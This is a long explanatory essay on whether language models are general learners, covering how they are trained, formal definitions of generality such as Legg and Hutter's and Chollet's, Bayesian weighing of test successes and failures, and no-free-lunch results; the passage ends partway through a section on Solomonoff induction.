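# Are language models general learners? What generality means and what successes and failures show

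## How language models learn, and the two inferences in dispute

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that write programs or search the web. A single model can now translate, sit law exams, write code and hold a conversation, but researchers disagree about what this range of abilities shows. Some think a language model is a general learner, meaning a system that can acquire many kinds of new skill from limited experience. Others think it is a very large collection of narrow skills, each learned from similar training material, and that it fails on tasks unlike that material.

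Forecasts of AI progress depend on the answer. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a series of essays that a writer called eggsyntax began in 2024, argues that if models cannot reason in new domains, and neither larger models nor better software around them can fix that, then human-level AI will require at least one more breakthrough. Evidence exists for both views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

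### Where the learning happens

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. A network's adjustable numbers, including its weights, are called parameters. The larger model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters.

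The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model receives a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the goal as making this sum as large as possible, averaged over the whole collection of text:

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.01 scores about −4.6. Training adjusts the weights to favour the higher score. DeepSeek did this over 33 trillion tokens. This stage of training doesn't specify which skills the model should learn, but much text is hard to predict without some skill. For example,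 to predict the last line of a worked sum, a model must either have stored that sum or have some way of doing it. The score is the same in both cases, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle.

Later training starts from the pretrained model, which has learned a great deal but can do little of it when asked. Developers first train it to imitate examples, usually instructions paired with good responses. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems that a program can grade and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), called this kind of reinforcement learning the major new stage of 2025.

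*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A rule compared each final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and we ignore a separate reward for layout, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right ones more probable. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Average accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

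The same arithmetic limits what the model can learn. If all 16 attempts fail, each one's score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, therefore concludes that reinforcement learning "is a sculptor, not a source". That may be slightly too simple. Training can make a rare success common, and once several such successes are common, the model may combine them in attempts it would almost never have made before.

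In its 2026 pipeline, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work and other domains. All of them started from the same pretrained network, and each learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained one model to reproduce what the specialists do. The result may look like a collection of separate skills, but we can't tell from the pipeline alone how much of each specialist's skill came from the shared pretraining and how much from its own training.

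The remaining kind of learning is in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples or instructions in its input, without any training or change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the first full account of it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They gave the model a short instruction, typically 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, and then a new case, and let it continue the text. On a simple task, removing stray symbols from a word, accuracy rose as they added examples, and it rose faster in larger models. Brown and colleagues left open whether this is really learning, and said their term covered both the possibility that the model learns a new task on the spot and the possibility that it recognises one from its training.

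When a session ends, the model loses whatever it took from its input. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The maximum input has grown from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to a million for DeepSeek-V4, so a session can now hold several long books. The "memory" that companies advertise in their chatbots is also input. The application stores text about the user and supplies it again later, as Kumari (2026) explains in *AI amnesia*.

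Notes of this kind can improve an agent's performance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) compared agents that shared one unchanging model, some with a written memory and some without, on 97 tasks with four trials each. On the first trial the agents were statistically indistinguishable, each solving between five and nine tasks. On later trials the agents with notes solved more, because they could apply rules they had written down after earlier failures. Each trial repeated the same tasks, however, so the result shows retention more than an ability to solve new problems.

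Training new material into a model's weights tends to overwrite what it learned before. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small open models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. With the relevant fact in its input, the model answered 91% of questions acceptably under lenient marking. The researchers then trained twenty facts into the weights one after another and asked about the first nineteen. Under stricter marking, the model got 1% right if it had been trained on a single repeated statement of each fact, and 46% if it had been trained on two dozen varied forms of each. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it usually still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than before training.

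The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes exceptions, methods that update some of a model's weights while it is in use. But in October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described models as largely static once deployed.

### Two questions inside the word "general"

People who ask whether a system is general may want to know how many things it can do, how readily it can learn to do new ones, or both. A phrasebook may cover forty languages, but it can't learn another. Someone who speaks only one language has less breadth, but with a good ear could be getting by in a second within a year.

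Much of the public argument fails to distinguish the two. Noema's 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* contrasts language models with older systems that each did a single task, and concludes that the key property of generality "has already been achieved". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see models' inability to keep learning after release as a major roadblock to truly general AI, perhaps the biggest. The first claim is about breadth and the second is about acquiring skills, so both could be true of the same model.

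Ability to learn raises a further question, which is what exactly does the learning. The training process as a whole takes in trillions of tokens and millions of graded attempts, and it produces skill in almost anything for which developers can find text or a grader. The finished model has fixed weights and whatever fits in its input. Someone who calls language models general learners might mean the process or the product, and evidence about one can say rather little about the other. (Researchers have proposed exact definitions of generality, and they differ on just these points.)

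### The two inferences

The inference from success runs as follows.

1. The model succeeds at many different tasks that people value.
2. Only a system that learns generally could succeed at so many.
3. So the model learns generally.

The best-known recent argument like this one is in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* article by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). They assess machines by the kind of evidence people use to assess each other, arranged in rising tiers. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, the lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next requires gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that leading models had met the first two and concluded that, by reasonable standards, there are now "artificial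 systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Their argument is about intelligence and has more steps than the bare form above, but it is persuasive for the same reason, which is that success of that range in a person would leave little room for doubt.

The inference from failure is its mirror image.

1. The model fails at something that most people find easy.
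2. A system with general understanding would not fail at it.
3. So the model has no general understanding.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), the first essay in eggsyntax's series, came close to stating outright that language models' failures show they can't reason generally. Models of the day did badly at planning problems that people manage without much trouble, and if the models could reason generally, "we wouldn't expect these sorts of problems to present a challenge". The essay suggested that their successes might be only simple extensions of examples from a vast training collection. After newer models handled most of the problems it had cited, eggsyntax moved a long way towards the opposite view.

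Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. The first premise is usually easy to check. Nearly all the disagreement is about the second, which is too absolute in both arguments. "Only a general learner could succeed" rules out any success by a narrow system, and "a system with understanding would not fail" rules out any failure by a general one. Hardly anyone believes either claim when it is put that way, so a better question is how likely a narrow system is to succeed and how likely a general one is to fail.

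### Weighing a result

There is a standard way to ask it. A result supports a hypothesis only so far as the result is more likely if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result | hypothesis) ÷ P(result | rival)

The odds after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however impressive the result looks.

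Suppose a colleague orders dinner in smooth Italian, and you think it equally likely that she speaks the language or memorised some phrases for the trip. Perhaps 90% of Italian speakers would order that smoothly, as would perhaps 60% of people who had memorised restaurant phrases. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so her order is weak evidence and raises your belief that she speaks Italian only from 50% to 60%. Then the waiter asks how she got her sunburn, and she tells him a story in Italian about a missed ferry. Perhaps 90% of speakers could do that, but only about 3% of memorisers, a ratio of 30. The odds that she speaks Italian are now 1.5 × 30 = 45 to 1, or about 98%.

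Suppose instead that you had only seen her fail to find the word for "corkscrew". Perhaps 30% of speakers would get stuck there and 90% of memorisers would. The ratio is one third, so your belief that she speaks Italian falls from 50% to 25%. The lapse is evidence against her speaking Italian, but it isn't proof. If you had already heard about the ferry, you would still be about 94% sure that she speaks it.

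The numbers are invented, and numbers for language models will be even rougher. The method is still useful because it makes each side say in advance which results its hypothesis makes unlikely. If the hypothesis that a model is "a collection of narrow competences" can be stretched to explain any success, then no success can count against it and no failure can count for it. The hypothesis that a model is a general learner has the same problem if it can be stretched to explain any failure.

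### Contamination and unfamiliar tasks

Two features of a test change the ratio most. One is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training material. Suppose someone posts worked solutions to a mathematics contest on a web forum, and a developer later trains a model on web text that includes them and reports the model's score on that contest. Before the solutions appeared, a system without general ability might have had a 10% chance of a high score, against 90% for a general one, a ratio of 9. Once the solutions are in the training text, the system without general ability might have an 85% chance through recall alone. The ratio then drops to barely above 1, so a high score is almost no evidence of general ability.

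Brown and colleagues faced this problem in 2020 because text from the web includes many of the tests that researchers post there. They estimated that the overlap between the tests and the training data made little difference to most of GPT-3's results. It might have inflated the scores on a few datasets, so they marked those results with an asterisk or left them out.

The opposite case is an out-of-distribution task, which differs from the training material in some way that matters to the task. The 2024 essay's leading example is a classic puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks. Researchers kept the rules but changed the words, so that instead of moving blocks, a solver might have one object "feast" another. This makes the puzzle much harder for a solver that relies on remembered block puzzles but, at least in principle, no harder for one that works from the stated rules. Success on the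 disguised version should therefore be strong evidence of general ability. The largest models of early 2024 scored almost zero on it. Within months a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did much better.

The early failures showed less than they seemed to, because the disguise made the puzzles harder in other ways, and a general reasoner might well have failed too. According to the essay itself, the new wording conflicted with normal English usage, and some versions replaced words with random strings that a person could barely follow either.

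It is also hard to say which tasks are out of distribution for a language model. Looking back 18 months later, eggsyntax knew of no good account of where the line falls. Some tasks are out of distribution for people too. Almost nobody can play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in their head without long practice, though its rules are simple, and we don't see that as a gap in human intelligence.

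## Definitions of generality and what each would require

Whether seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe should count against people depends on which tasks a general system has to handle. Researchers disagree widely about which tasks those are, and about whether it matters how a system acquired its skills. Several of their definitions are of intelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as a person. Each still includes an account of generality that could be used to assess a language model.

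### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offered the widest definition. After surveying what psychologists and others had said about intelligence, they settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned that phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, meaning anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, and Υ(π) is its score. Each μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to the agent's actions with new observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment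 that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test will answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but most people wouldn't consider 58 the intelligent answer.

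IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns a lot of reward in one environment, which has a small weight, and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that program earns at least a little reward in a huge number of environments.

Legg and Hutter's intelligence score can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, for every environment. They suggested estimating the score by generating random programs, running each as an environment and weighting the agent's results by program length. A language model would play many small invented games through text and have to infer each goal from the rewards alone. It would score higher the more of the simple games it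 worked out. The score has no pass mark, and the ranking of two agents can change with the computer language used to measure program length.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them. This weighting matters a good deal for language models. Translating Portuguese contracts is useful work, but any environment that contains Portuguese and contract law takes a very long program to describe, so the skill adds almost nothing to Υ. A model could lose most of the abilities people pay for and its Υ score would barely change.

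### Skill for a given amount of knowledge and experience

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task known in advance tells us little about intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In his formula, a system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks is the average, across those tasks, of

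ω × θ × Σ Prob(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)

ω is the value we place on the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and Prob(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula, so a system that only sometimes learns the task gets a lower score.

GD, P and E are amounts of information, each divided by the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors (P) are the share of that program the system has before training. Experience (E) is the relevant new information that training supplies. Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share still missing given the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If P is 0.1, E is 0.4 and GD is 0.5, the fraction GD ÷ (P + E) is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1.

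Chollet gives an example of generalisation difficulty in which a system has to label points on a line. In training, it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. "True above zero" is about the simplest rule that fits, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A system that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly. When the simplest rule that fits the training data also works on new data, the task has a generalisation difficulty of zero, and skill at it counts for nothing in Chollet's measure, however impressive it looks.

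Experience includes only what is new to the system. If a system learns all it needs from the first ten of a hundred examples, only those ten count, whereas all hundred count for a slower learner that needs them all.

A system that can already do a task when training begins scores poorly on this measure, because the task requires almost no generalisation. A language model's enormous range of existing skills therefore adds very little to its score, though many people call it general solely because of that range.

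The formula could apply to either the training process or the finished model. Chollet's example of an "intelligent system" is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, and he treats the finished network as only the "skill program" it produces. In-context learning suggests that the finished model could also be the learner, with everything it took from pretraining as its priors and the examples in its input as its experience.

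Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, think the answer depends on which of the two readings is used. In their view, models can learn a task if someone builds a suitable training environment for it, but struggle to perform or quickly learn tasks they haven't been trained on.

To do well as a finished model, a language model would have to reach a fixed level of skill on tasks its developers could not have foreseen, from about as few examples as a person needs. Chollet adds that the tasks should draw only on knowledge that everyone starts with, which he takes to cover objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. His ARC puzzles are designed this way. Like Υ, this measure cannot be computed exactly. The main difficulty in practice is estimating P, because nobody knows how much of the solution to a given puzzle is already in the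 tens of trillions of tokens of training text.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The disagreement is small, because Chollet himself says that other definitions may be valid and that he only wants his to be useful.

### Breadth and depth, with people as the yardstick

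Most definitions of AGI are based on how many human tasks a system can do and how well, rather than on formulas like these. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on both. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. As of September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

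An essay in Noema argues that language models are already AGIs. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that it has to come with performance, since a model that can attempt mathematics but is often wrong isn't yet general enough. They also say that a definition should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. They include learning new skills among the required abilities, so a giant lookup table would fail. Without that requirement, a system that had simply memorised enough could qualify.

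According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this scheme classes systems as either "narrow" or "general". They propose five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

To place a language model on these levels, testers would need a representative list of cognitive tasks, scores from skilled adults on each, and some tests that require the model to learn something new. No standard list existed in 2023. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, still finds that existing efforts miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless defines AGI as the "Competent" level and judges current models superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

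Psychologists have long measured the breadth of people's abilities. One theory, from Cattell and Horn, separates crystallised ability, which is stored knowledge and practised skill, from fluid ability, which is solving problems without a stored method. An accountant relies mostly on crystallised ability to fill in her fortieth tax return, but more on fluid ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar board game by watching other people play. Chollet uses the same vocabulary when he calls skill "merely the crystallized output of the process of intelligence".

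A later version, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, has sixteen broad abilities, listed in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory to machines. It leaves out physical and sensory abilities such as smell and touch, and derives ten abilities from the rest. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both versatility and proficiency. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

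| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model is current, although Hendrycks and colleagues still gave these two totals on their website in August 2026. The rows about learning are the most telling. The score for on-the-spot reasoning, which is close to fluid ability, rose from 0 to 7 in two years. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which means taking in new information and keeping it. This fits the amnesia between sessions described earlier. To reach 100, a model would have to learn and retain stories, procedures and a user's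 preferences.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against adding up the scores, because strength in one ability can hide the total absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero because it scored zero for storage. The objection matters less at the top of the scale, because a system that completely lacks one ability can't get a total above 90.

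*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a more serious limit for the question of general learning, which is that the definition requires a system to cover the ten areas but not to transfer its skills to unfamiliar conditions. A developer might therefore achieve a high score by training for each area separately, as Chollet feared. Hendrycks and colleagues make this harder by specifying kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions that a developer could train on.

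### Evenness across levels of difficulty

An average score doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates how much an agent can do from how evenly it performs across tasks. By its definition, an agent is fully general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty, even a low one, so a simple assistant that reliably does every easy task could be more general than a highly capable specialist.

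Their measure starts from a curve, ψ(h), which is the share of problems of difficulty h that the agent solves. Four quantities follow:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1 ÷ S

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. M is larger when more of the agent's successes are on hard problems. Spread, S, is zero when the successes are concentrated as much as possible on the easiest problems. Generality, Γ, is the inverse of spread.

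Three hypothetical agents face problems whose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10. Agent A solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Agent B solves half the problems at every level. Agent C solves nothing below 5 and everything above it. All three get 50% right and have a capability of 5. For A, M is 12.5, the spread is 0 and generality is infinite. For B, M is 25, the spread is 5 and generality is 0.2. For C, M is 37.5, the spread is about 7.1 and generality is about 0.14. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a version of generality that runs from −1 to +1, on which A scores +1, B 0 and C −1.

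A language model would do well on this criterion if it solved nearly every problem up to some level of difficulty and almost none beyond it. At a given level of capability, failures on easy problems lower the score more than failures on hard ones, so this definition best suits inferring from a model's failures that it is not general.

How general a system appears depends on how difficulty is defined. If difficulty is the share of people who fail a problem, a calculator is very uneven, since it does sums that almost everyone fails but can't answer easy questions such as what colour grass is. If difficulty is the amount of computing a problem takes, the result might be quite different. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow difficulty to be measured from the problem itself or from other agents' results. When they graded 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, changing the difficulty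 measure changed which program was the most general.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want researchers to stop asking whether models are intelligent and to measure generality as average performance:

G = average of f(t), over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is how often each task comes up. They argue that intelligence has no agreed definition, and that the models that do best on puzzle tests are not reliably the ones people prefer or the best at practical jobs. In their example, engineers want a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer can train it on all three without first deciding whether athletic intelligence exists.

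On this view, a language model shows its generality by doing well on a large, representative sample of tasks. The result largely depends on which tasks the sample is meant to represent. If they are things people already ask chatbots to do, a model could get a high average score without being able to learn anything new.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average is not enough, since one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore also use Γ, but they define spread differently, as the scatter of an agent's successes around their average difficulty. Under this definition, agents A and C both have a spread of about 3.2 and are equally general, although C fails every easy problem. An agent that solved everything up to difficulty 10 would have a spread of about 9.1, so it would count as less general than A, which solves half as much. Neither result occurs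 with the original formula.

### Four senses of "general learner"

Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, ask what it would take for the learner itself to be general. Their subject is language, and in particular the old dispute over whether children need inborn biases to learn it. They distinguish four things that people might mean by a general learner:

- a learner with no bias towards any particular language;
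- a learner that can acquire any language, given enough training;
- a "vanilla" learner, one that somebody could take off the shelf without much thought;
- a learner that handles language in the same way as everything else, with no separate machinery for it.

No learner is general in the sense of having no bias. Training examples alone never determine the right answers for new cases, so a learner must tend to favor some guesses over others. Without such a tendency, it could at best repeat its training data. The no-free-lunch theorems make a related point mathematically. Given the same ambiguous data, networks of some designs infer rules about nested structure, while networks of other designs infer rules about the order of items.

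Language models' biases also differ from ours. Researchers have found strings of words that mean nothing to people but make a model name a country's capital more reliably than an English question does. A child who learns English doesn't also learn to respond to such strings. But people have biases too, so if biases stop a learner from being general, no person is a general learner either.

Being able to learn any language with enough training is a much weaker requirement. Chemla and Nefdt note that the mathematical results on this ability allow potentially infinite training, show only approximate learning and cover only some languages. A system could meet this requirement and still need an enormous amount of data for everything it learned.

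Their most original argument is that a language model isn't a vanilla learner, meaning one with no design specially suited to language, because developers optimise it twice. Training adjusts its weights, and then companies and researchers compare models on benchmarks (standard tests) and build the next generation from the designs that score best, much as natural selection works on a species. After many rounds, the surviving designs suit language very well. So the fact that such a network can learn English doesn't show that an arbitrary learner could, or that children manage without inborn help.

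Selection of this kind also weakens the evidence from benchmarks. When a benchmark has been public for several years, its scores have influenced which models developers build and keep. Even if none of its questions leaked into the training text, this selection can explain a high score without general ability, so the likelihood ratio falls much as it does with contamination. A test devised after the model is finished provides better evidence.

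Selection can favour adaptable learners as well as specialised ones. Chollet makes this point about evolution, noting that human bodies evolved, roughly speaking, for running in the savanna, yet people swim the Channel and play basketball. If researchers keep selecting models for performance on hundreds of dissimilar benchmarks, they might well end up with adaptable models.

Chemla and Nefdt observe that a large network could contain two smaller ones, each with its own task, and a switch that sends every input to the right one. From outside, it would look like a single system with two abilities. DeepSeek's merged specialists might likewise remain separate parts within one model. But this possibility isn't evidence that a model has separate parts, and Chemla and Nefdt say that modules are just as hard to prove or rule out in a brain.

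The dispute over language models is about a kind of general learner that doesn't quite match any of the four definitions. It is closest to the learner that can acquire any language, but it must acquire a wide range of skills instead of languages, and its training is limited. Such a learner can have biases, and it needs good ones all the more if it must learn from few examples.

### One hundred tasks, learned quickly and slowly

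Suppose two systems end up solving the same 100 tasks equally well. Quick needed ten examples of each task and Slow needed a million.

| Criterion | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Depends on when scoring starts | It counts reward, and learning affects reward only if it happens during scoring |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Quick ahead, if both began with the same knowledge | Experience is in the denominator |
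| Levels of AGI | Equal on the 100 tasks | Only tests of learning new skills could separate them |
| Ten-ability score | Equal on the 100 tasks | Only the parts about learning and new problems could separate them |
| Evenness across difficulty | Equal | They solve the same problems at the same difficulties |
| Average performance | Equal | They have the same average |

A test of universal intelligence might include an environment that gives a reward of 0.001 for each correct answer over 1,000 rounds, where every round also serves as an example. If both systems start with no training, Quick loses about ten rounds to learning and collects about 0.99, while Slow is still guessing after all 1,000. If both start fully trained, they collect the same amount.

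This example applies Chollet's formula to invented numbers. Both systems start with P = 0.1, have a GD of 0.5, and always succeed in the end, and ω and θ are 1. Quick learns what it needs from ten examples, with E = 0.4, and scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. Slow learns so little from each example that the same information keeps being new to it, and its E adds up to 40. It scores 0.5 ÷ 40.1, or about 0.012. The true gap is probably wider, because Slow's million examples are likely to include most of the test cases, which would lower its GD.

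Suppose instead that Quick had already trained for years on tasks closely related to the 100. It still needs only ten examples of each of the 100, but P is 0.95, E is 0.03 and GD is 0.02. Its score falls to about 0.02, hardly better than Slow's. A language model that picks up a task from ten examples in its input could be like either version of Quick, and we can't tell which without knowing what it had already learned in pretraining.

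### Whether people would qualify

Hongler and colleagues ask whether people are general by any definition of this kind. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would score under their definition. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments. But because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the senses, they wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might do better overall.

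Chollet thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. People are good at packing shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and practically helpless in four. They can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules for finding one. He therefore measures generality only over a chosen range of tasks. He recommends the range that matters to people, so people pass the test partly because its tasks were chosen to suit them.

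People are not especially even, either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people, who averaged 0.31 on the scale from −1 to +1. About 13% of them scored below zero, meaning they tended to fail more on the easier mazes. On puzzles about continuing a series of letters, 48 people averaged 0.45. In another set of tests, simple learning programs were more even than people.

Hendrycks and colleagues use well-educated adults as the standard for their ten abilities, so such adults should do well on them. But someone born deaf could lose most of the 10 points for auditory processing without being any worse at learning.

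Morris and colleagues' levels may be the hardest definition for an individual to meet. They compare a person's performance on each task with that of people who have the relevant skill, and the list of tasks could include writing a computer program, reading Finnish or solving a differential equation, none of which the typical adult can do. Few people would be "Competent" at most of such a list, though the typical adult can learn almost any one task on it, given time and a teacher.

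## Mathematical results on general learning

A typical adult can learn almost any one task on a long list, but no learner, human or machine, can learn every possible task. Mathematicians proved a version of this limit in the 1990s. They have since proved a good deal about what language models could compute in principle, but much less about what training teaches them.

### Why no learner wins on average

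The no-free-lunch theorem is about learners that see some labelled examples and must predict the labels of new ones. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible problems with two labels.

Suppose there are only three points, A, B and C, and each has the label 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner, Copy, guesses that C has the same label as B, and another, Flip, guesses the opposite.

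| A | B | C | Copy | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Both rules predict C correctly in four of the eight labelings, and no other rule would do better. For any labels of A and B, exactly two of the eight labelings fit, one with C as 0 and one with C as 1, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The same holds for a million points when the learner has seen all but one.

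Testing several methods on the available data and keeping the best one doesn't help either. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that this procedure is itself a learning algorithm. A scientist who chooses among the same methods in a different way will therefore do equally well on average over all possible problems.

The theorem depends on giving every problem equal weight. The same paper describes a learner's performance as an inner product of two lists, each with one entry for every possible answer. In the toy case, this means multiplying the probability of each labeling by 1 if the learner gets it right and by 0 if not, then adding the results. With equal probabilities, Copy and Flip both score 0.5. If "all 0" and "all 1" instead each have probability 0.4, and the other six labelings share the remaining 0.2 equally, Copy scores about 0.87 and Flip about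 0.13.

A learner therefore needs a bias, as Chemla and Nefdt also observed, and the bias has to suit the problems the learner will face. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that the theorems presuppose learners that work from data alone. Standard algorithms also start from a model, a set of assumptions about what the answer could look like, and we can justify the algorithms relative to that model.

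### An ideal learner that prefers simple explanations

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are very different from a uniform random sample of all possible problems. Almost all possible data is patternless. Of all strings of a million bits, at most about one in a thousand can be produced by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string. Real data usually has a much shorter description. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in most of the datasets they tried, which would have been almost impossible if the labels were random.

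In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner for a world like this. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and favours short ones in the same way that Legg and Hutter favour simple environments:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The learner predicts what comes next by averaging the programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. Suppose it has seen 01010101. A 20-bit program might print 01 forever, and a 30-bit program might print 01 four times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so if these were the only two programs, the learner would give a 99.9% probability that the next digit is 0. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says the method follows both Occam's razor and Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits.

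*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an error bound for this method, called Solomonoff induction. If some program generates the sequence, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most 2 ln 2 times the program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, that is about 139 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. The choice of programming language changes the bound only by a constant, though the constant may be large.

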